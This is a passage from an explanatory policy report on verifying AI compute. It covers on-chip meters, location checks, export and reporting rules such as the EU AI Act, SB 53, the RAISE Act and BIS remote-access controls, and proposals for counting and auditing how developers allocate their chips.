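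The second design would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and would need fresh authorisation to continue. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the blocks would be too small for defences against physical attack.

In the third design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It could count FLOP without double-counting, and it would be easier to protect. But it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

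Ansari uses an earlier estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had begun in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published research, made without surveying experts, and confidential work at chip companies may be further ahead.

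Perfect security may not be necessary. Ansari argues that a meter should make cheating cost companies more than compliance, and should leave evidence for inspectors if a state tampers with it. Even then, each meter would count only the work of its own chip. The total would still omit Company B's 2,000 missing GPUs and any older chips made without meters.

### Location checks

A location check uses the same kind of signed reply and times how long it takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server that challenged it:

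maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip may be much closer, because cables and computers add delay. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

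Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That may be enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China. It can't reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres, so it won't show whether a GPU is still in the hall named in an audit report. It also can't show who is using the chip remotely.

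Nvidia first presented its fleet software as optional and said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology. But on 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, would have to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence, if they were outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

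The purpose is to let these companies show American export officials which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. But Nvidia gave no start date or list of chip models, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no disclosed penalty for failing to comply.

### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would go further by directing the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put a companion version into its annual defence bill, according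 to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the measure in the final defence package. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. The package had not yet passed, although Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

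The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

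The bill allows methods other than signed replies from chips. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as possible methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March text, which accepts periodic on-site audits or inventories and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest company would have time to prepare.

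An on-site inventory could help more with the enrolment problem than a location signal. An inspector who visits the right hall and counts its GPUs may find some that have never sent a reply. But the March text applies only to chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries, so it would not cover a developer that trained an undisclosed model in the United States with chips bought there.

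## What the law makes companies report about compute

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips sent abroad. Other reporting duties are triggered by the compute used to train a model, the size of a cluster, the identity of a customer or the power supply of a building. Each trigger also limits what a government learns. Reports about models leave out chips that haven't yet been used to train a large one, and a government can't tell from reports about buildings what the tenants compute.

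The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all apply to models. The United States once planned to collect reports on computing clusters, and a proposed treaty would require registration of far smaller ones. Since November 2026, an American export rule has required suppliers to ask who rents their chips. The EU also collects energy figures from data centres.

| Trigger | Who reports | To whom | What falls outside |
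|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | The model's provider | European Commission | Most models kept for internal use; chips and sites |
| Model trained with more than 10^26 operations (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The developer | The public and a state office | Chips and sites; most facts about unreleased models |
| Cluster faster than 10^20 operations a second (Executive Order 14110, revoked) | The cluster's owner | US Commerce Department | Smaller clusters, however many a company has |
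| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (treaty proposal) | Owners, through their governments | An international body | Very small clusters |
| Customer based in China or another listed country (US export rule, 2026) | Chip suppliers and data centres | US Commerce Department | Sites in the United States; customers from other countries |
| Building with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment (EU energy rules) | The data centre's owner or operator | A European database | Tenants' chips and workloads; sites outside the EU |

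### Models above a training threshold

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model passes this threshold or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Companies reserve compute for large runs well in advance, so the duty can arise before training finishes. The hypothetical tenant with 20,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks of training at 40 per cent utilisation, and would have known from its plans that it would do so.

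Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that another model produces. A provider that added up only the hours on its "training cluster" could therefore leave out work done on chips it normally uses for inference. The provider may calculate the total from the model's design or, with the formula given earlier, from the hardware. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.1 × 10^25.

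The provider must also keep technical documentation that states the computational resources and time used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers one model, and needn't list the provider's other chips or the sites where the training took place.

California's threshold is ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

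Every such developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but need not give its training compute. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) describes a requirement that they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

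New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same risk frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and in both states companies must state in an incident report whether internal use of a model was involved. New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

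The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a filing that California does not, in a section on disclosure by large frontier developers. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, writing before the governor signed the final text, a large developer files this statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners. A regulator would learn from it whom to ask about compute, but not how much compute the company had.

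### Clusters above a certain size

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They would have had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Those facts are more useful for finding excluded or undeclared capacity than anything in the three laws on models.

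Until the department wrote its own definition, a reportable cluster was a set of machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed in a 16-bit format. The order didn't name a format, and H100s are twice as fast in an 8-bit one, so 50,000 would reach the threshold.

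In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters that met the executive order's computing speed threshold and on training runs above 10^26 operations, including those planned for the next six months. BIS raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and excluded sparsity, which raises a chip's nominal speed by skipping some of the arithmetic, from the computing speed calculation. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

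The two thresholds in the proposal complemented each other. A hall with 90,000 H100s would have been too small to report as a cluster, but at 40 per cent utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in about 32 days, and a company that used it for a training run of that size would have had to report the run. If the company owned two such halls in different cities and used neither for a large run, it would not have had to report either hall to BIS, although together they held 180,000 chips.

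A much lower threshold would close most of that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that countries register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers. The threshold is so low because the treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need almost 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. However, the register would also include many universities and small companies with no prospect of training a frontier model.

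### Customers who rent chips abroad

Export controls used to apply to the physical chip, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could seemingly rent time on them in Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

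The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

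The new provision, quoted in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), defines a significant volume as more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A customer running 758 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is low for a rule aimed at frontier training.

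BIS now interprets an older control, from 2023, as requiring a licence if a Chinese company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese company. The company uses less than half of the compute, so the older control may not apply, but its share is more than five times the new threshold.

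The supplier is expected to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and to be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from outside the listed countries if it trains models for a company in a listed country or provides models to one.

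A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later wants to provide more than the threshold to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027.

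These questions may lead to better records than the audits described earlier. According to Mondaq's advisory, published before the rule, companies that only housed their tenants' GPU servers may have assumed export controls did not concern them. Katten now advises data centres outside the United States to track the compute they allocate to each group of customers across linked sites, and to write audit rights into their contracts. A verifier could use the same records to learn how much compute a developer rents.

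### What the export rule leaves out

Data centres in the United States are the largest omission. Chips installed there have not been exported, so the rule as written does not cover a Chinese company that rents them in Virginia. The newsletter ChinaTalk predicts that the government will address this. The rule also does not cover an American developer that rents chips in Norway for a secret training run, because it applies based on who the customer is, regardless of what the customer does.

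BIS adds up a customer's access across data centres only if the centres are linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital connections. Capacity at unconnected sites may therefore be left out of the total. This hardly matters for one large pre-training run, since the chips need fast links anyway, but it matters more for experiments, which a company can divide among separate sites.

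The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it receives and what checks the supplier made. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. But the same chips can train a model, so BIS would need to see how the customer used them. Katten also points out an inconsistency, as a passage in the rule's introduction suggests that data centres serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

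Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Shipments to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports with detailed product information. Those reports could help build a register of chips, but it would cover only the exempt recipients in these five countries.

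The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, because BIS had supported a bill to grant such powers and Congress has not passed it.

### How much Chinese compute is rented abroad

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates compute rented abroad at roughly a fifth of China's total supply in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, but it has since changed its model, so the lower figure isn't evidence that China rented less over the summer.

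The rented share is higher for compute suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of it is rented, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than China's domestic ones. ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel", and they depend partly on guesses about who the tenants are. For example, the data centre company DayOne earns 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk infers this is ByteDance.

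Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could visit all three in a week. But Epoch's figure covers only sites it has found and linked to Chinese tenants, so it can't be used to estimate how much capacity remains undeclared.

BIS expects about a hundred additional licence applications a year. It will decide them case by case and has not said what factors it will consider. ChinaTalk considers the rule's practical reach the largest unknown in its model, because BIS may grant many licences, interpret the recommender exception generously or miss companies that rent through intermediaries.

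### Buildings above a certain power

Electricity is harder to leave out of a report than chips, because a utility also measures it. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts to report annually on such things as total energy use, the power demand of the installed equipment and water use. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

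An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can run nearly 400 of them. The table below compares this threshold with the other hardware thresholds, again assuming 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold | Approximate size in H100s | Training FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 5 × 10^22 |
| EU energy reporting | 385 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
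| US rule on rented compute | 758 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |

The European threshold of 500 kilowatts is low enough to include any building that could hold a frontier training cluster, but it also includes buildings that hold only ordinary web servers. The power figure gives only an upper limit on the number of AI chips. A building with 50 megawatts of computing equipment could contain at most about 38,000 H100s, and might contain none.

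Compliance has also been poor. By the Commission's count, a little over a third of the data centres in scope reported in the first round, so a missing report is weak evidence of concealment. The database publishes combined figures and keeps those for individual sites confidential, so outside researchers can't look up a particular building.

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose both GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Regulators could then compare the two figures, and a data centre that imported 5,000 GPUs but drew enough power for 20,000 would warrant an inspection.

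### Training an unreleased model on unattested hardware

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model on 60,000 H100s in Texas. The run takes 96 days at 40 per cent utilisation and uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold and 20 times the EU's. The developer's SOC 2 report covers its customer service at two other sites, and no chip in Texas sends signed reports to anyone outside the company.

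A developer's duties are the same with or without an attestation. The laws on models count operations wherever they take place, so the developer must include the Texas run even if no auditor visited the hall. Its duties do depend heavily on whether it releases the model.

| Law | If the model stays inside the company | If the company releases it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually nothing | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold; technical documentation |
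| SB 53, revenue above $500 million | Risk framework; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | The same, plus a transparency report by the day of deployment |
| SB 53, lower revenue | Incident reports | Incident reports; a transparency report by the day of deployment |
| RAISE Act, large developer, from 2027 | Disclosure statement before developing or operating the model in New York; risk framework; incident reports | The same, plus a transparency report |

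In the EU, release means placing the model on the European market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A recital in the Act's introductory text also exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that plans a European launch should therefore notify the Commission early, but one that intends to keep its model to itself probably doesn't have to. The duty is less clear for a model that stays inside the company but writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe, because the product may depend on it.

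California's law covers internal use more directly, but only for large developers. If the Texas developer assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, it would have to send a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. The summary might reveal that a powerful unreleased model existed, but it would not have to include the FLOP total, the number of chips or the address of the hall.

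A developer with $10 billion from investors and hardly any revenue would have to report even less. It could do the same training run, keep the model inside the company and have nothing to report under SB 53 unless a critical safety incident occurred. Revenue is a poor guide to how much compute a company can afford, although it gives a reasonable idea of how many customers the company has.

The other rules in the first table would require no further reporting in this case, because the chips are in the United States, the customer is American and the building is outside the EU. The revoked executive order would have required a report on the training run but not on the cluster, whose 16-bit speed was below the threshold of 100,000 H100s.

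### Duties that nobody can easily check

The Office of Emergency Services could not tell whether the Texas developer's summary was complete, because the office has no register of the developer's chips to compare it with. The public can't help check it, because *SB 53* exempts these reports from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments of internal models public. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), an analysis for a state assembly committee, amendments removed that requirement and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

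The penalty applies to each violation and is enforced by the state's Attorney General, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the Texas run would cost about $280 million. A $1 million fine for failing to report would add little to that, although the damage to the company's reputation could be much greater.

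Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to verify those claims. They expect the state to need a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. Even a stronger system would start with the models a company had disclosed, though laws requiring independent audits could strengthen its checks.

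The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its requests for documents, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it learns of a model that the provider should have reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk without waiting for the provider. But the Commission has to hear about the model first, and the Act does not give it a count of the provider's chips that could make it suspect an undisclosed model.

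The American export rule deals with non-disclosure better, because a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers may lose its supply of chips. If developers had a comparable duty, failing to account for their compute would count against them. Under SB 53, the people most likely to expose a missing report are the developer's own employees, whom the law protects if they report certain dangers. According to the committee analysis, amendments removed contractors from this protection, and contractors may be the ones who install and maintain the machines.

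## How to set the boundary and count the compute inside it

None of the laws described above requires a developer to account for all its chips. A company that wants to show how it uses its compute, or a regulator that wants to require this, has to set the system boundary itself by deciding whose compute counts, whether to include spare and uninstalled hardware, and which service lines to cover.

An invented developer will serve as the example from here on. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents in five groups.

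| Group | H100-equivalents | Who owns the chips | Who runs the machines | In the developer's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own site | 200,000 | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Rented | 180,000 | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Yes |
| Colocation hall | 60,000 | Developer | Developer | No |
| Joint venture | 40,000 | The venture | Partner company | No |
| Newly delivered | 20,000 | Developer | Nobody yet | No |

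The cloud provider reserves its 180,000 chips for the developer. In the colocation hall, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and the developer looks after its own machines. The developer and its partner each own half of the joint venture, and their agreement lets the developer run jobs on all 40,000 of the venture's chips. The developer's report covers 380,000 H100-equivalents and excludes 120,000.

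### Whose compute counts

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have long had to decide how to count those from joint ventures and leased equipment. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for these reports, offers two approaches. Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions from each operation in proportion to the company's ownership share. Under the control approach, it counts all emissions from the operations it controls and none from the rest. Control can be financial or operational, and a company has operational control if it has the authority to set and carry out an operation's working rules.

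The table below applies these approaches to the invented developer and adds two rules based on the right to use a chip. Figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Boundary rule | Own site | Rented | Colocation | Joint venture | Newly delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | 200 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 380 |
| Equity share | 200 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 300 |
| Operational control of the machines | 200 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 280 |
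| Right to use, installed chips only | 200 | 180 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 480 |
| Right to use, all delivered chips | 200 | 180 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 500 |

The developer could choose any of these rules, apply it honestly and report a total anywhere from 280,000 to 500,000.

Adding up several companies' reports can also give the wrong total if the companies use different rules. If the developer uses equity share and its partner uses operational control, the developer reports 20,000 of the venture's chips and the partner reports all 40,000, for a total of 60,000. If they swap rules, the developer reports none and the partner reports 20,000, so half the chips go unreported. A regulator can prevent both errors by requiring every company to use the same rule.

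Even a uniform control rule would work less well for compute than for emissions. Whoever runs a factory boiler usually also decides how much fuel it burns. With a rented GPU, the cloud provider replaces failed parts and updates the firmware, but the developer chooses the jobs, and anyone looking for undisclosed training needs to know who that developer is.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol deals with a similar gap by separating a company's direct emissions from those it causes through its purchases and the rest of its supply chain. Two companies may then report the same tonne of carbon dioxide on different lines, but it is double-counted only if someone adds those lines together. However, the protocol's corporate standard made most supply-chain reporting optional. If a compute report made the line for rented chips optional, a developer would be tempted to leave it blank, even though verifiers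 need that line most.

The gap between the compute a company owns and the compute it uses can be large. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity that includes roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord*. Under an ownership rule, all of these GPUs would appear in SpaceX's report and none in Google's. The article also points out that a company with this much hardware can use some of it and lease out the rest, so SpaceX's total alone would be a poor measure of what SpaceX itself could train.

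Researchers who estimate national totals often count by access for this reason. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the chips inside China to those it can use remotely, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An ownership count would have missed the rented compute, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* later put at about a fifth of the supply.

The wording of a boundary rule can also leave it unclear whether rented chips count. The US export control of October 2023 applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The National Law Review explains that the rule did not expressly address whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it. An attestation that covers "our compute" would have the same ambiguity.

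In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database accounting for all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. That wording sets the boundary by use rather than ownership, so rented chips and chips in a joint venture count whenever the company's jobs run on them.

Counting hours also prevents most double counting. The developer and its partner may both have the right to use the same 40,000 chips, but only one of them can use a given chip for a given hour, unless they split the hour. Idle hours are harder to assign because neither company used them, so both could leave them out. A report on shared hardware therefore needs a rule for idle hours, such as requiring whoever runs the machines to report them.

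### Compute bought as a service

A developer can benefit from other companies' compute without renting their chips, by buying training data those companies generate. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, describes how an outside company could generate a model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, or other training data, and send them to the developer. The developer's own logs would record the training on that data but not the compute used to generate it.

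AI Futures Project discussed a rule that would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for outside customers. Its best guess was that companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data from others, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. A ban on buying AI-generated data would be hard to apply, because companies buy data for many purposes and the seller may not know how much of it a model wrote.

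Dean and Larsen count external compute among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can exploit it without lying outright. They recommend that each report state that the company is not using compute in this way. This would replace an omission with a claim for which the company could be held liable.

The risk extends to ordinary subscriptions. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) considers a rule that makes a company wait before using its newest model internally. The company might avoid the wait by using another company's publicly available model for its own AI research, so a verifier would have to check for that too.

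Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a company buying such services often won't know how much compute the supplier used, but will know what it paid. They would allow a reasonable estimate based on the market price of compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $30 million invoice for generated data would correspond to 15 million GPU-hours.

This rough estimate is too high if much of the price covers staff and profit, and it depends on the date. The price of renting H100s on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year, according to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If $2 is the new price, the old one was $1.25, and the invoiced amount would have bought 24 million GPU-hours a year earlier.

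### Spare, idle and uninstalled chips

A cluster's hardware may be at any of several stages: announced, ordered, received, installed or in service.

Announcements are a poor basis for an inventory. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Hindustan Times that companies had announced many projects and then cancelled them or built far less than promised. Contracts can also overstate the compute available. Google's payments to SpaceX are subject to a ramp-up, so well under 110,000 GPUs may be available in the first months.

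Delivered chips are different because the company can install them. Dean and Larsen's method keeps unused hardware in the total and reports it as idle. The idle category covers machines that are switched off or not in use, including new racks that haven't started work, equipment that is down, and hot spares (working machines kept ready to replace any that fail). The invented developer's 20,000 new chips, 4 per cent of its 500,000, would therefore appear in the report as idle before they did any work.

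Hot spares belong in the total because they run the same software on the same network as the machines around them, and a company can put them to work within minutes. If a company reported only chips "in production", it could describe several thousand working GPUs as spares and leave them out.

The date of installation also affects the total. If the developer installs its 20,000 new chips halfway through a 30-day month, they can provide 7.2 million GPU-hours that month. Counting chips only on the first day would miss those hours, while counting them only on the last day and multiplying by 30 days would double the figure to 14.4 million. A report that covers a period should therefore list the chips with the dates they entered and left service.

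### Service lines and small sites

A company can also narrow its report by leaving out chips used for certain purposes. If the invented developer left out the chips that serve customers, say a fifth of the 380,000 in its report, the total would fall by another 76,000. It could later use many of those chips for training. The safest approach is to include every service line and use the logs to establish what each one did.

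Very small sites are a more reasonable omission, since nobody can inspect every server room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers excluding data centres that have few AI chips or that could not support a large training run. But it warns that groups of about 5,000 chips at different sites could carry out a large run by training one model together, which is called distributed training. If an agreement banned such runs, a government that wanted to cheat would have a reason to spread its chips out, so verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

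A cut-off for each site therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total number of chips omitted. With a cut-off of 5,000 chips, a developer could leave out ten sites of 4,500 chips each, a total of 45,000. If the rule also capped omitted chips at 1 per cent of the developer's total, the invented developer could leave out no more than 5,000.

### From job logs to a published report

Once the boundary is set, someone has to find out how the chips inside it were used. Dean and Larsen propose a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular report of how a company divides its compute among uses, checked by an outside auditor.

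The count begins with a log of every job, or workload. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with other details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who is responsible | What else the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; jobs and agents that it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
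| Internal use of models | The internal access key | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training; research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; number of tokens; transcript; the jobs it monitors |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The log omits transcripts where the company has promised not to store what the user and the model wrote, a policy called zero data retention.

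The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a training program, and the agent launches 40 experiments. A log of only the conversation would show a few GPU-hours of internal use. The links connect that conversation to the experiments, which may have used thousands of GPU-hours.

The company then converts its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit formats by the H100's. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit formats. A chip that matches the H100's 16-bit speed, and runs at that same speed in 8-bit formats, would therefore count as one H100-equivalent by the 16-bit measure but half of one by the 8-bit measure. A company with 50,000 such chips could report them as 25,000 H100-equivalents instead of 50,000 by choosing the 8-bit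 measure.

Peak speed also doesn't account for memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is in practice, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that readers can at least recalculate the total using their own.

The next step, and the hardest, is to sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't. AI classifiers and human reviewers would share the work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This includes training more capable models, experimenting with better algorithms, and generating or filtering data. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large advances in capabilities with compute classified as non-capabilities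 work.

Three months earlier, AI Futures Project had doubted that a regulator could draw this line, because the company knows far more than the regulator and most research mixes safety and capabilities work. It preferred a rule requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would gain little by disguising capabilities research as safety work if its competitors could read the results. But to keep the company's best methods secret, researchers might avoid using them in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

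After estimating idle time, the company has a complete division of its compute. Dean and Larsen give an illustration:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, with output that feeds into training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

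They add the 2 per cent to the 64 per cent, for a capabilities share of 66 per cent. The 2 per cent category exists because a company can use the same GPU-hour to serve a customer and collect training material.

The company might publish such a report every two weeks. The report would include the shares, the conversion ratios, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, selected with probability in proportion to the compute they used. If each draw were independent, a project that used 5 per cent of the compute in this category would have about a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

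Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the risk framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and moving it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect the liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves, for fear of signing something false. But executives could still lie, and employees could conceal work from them. When they reposted the proposal on AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent and were not very confident in any one detail.

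### Why the inventory and the allocation both need checking

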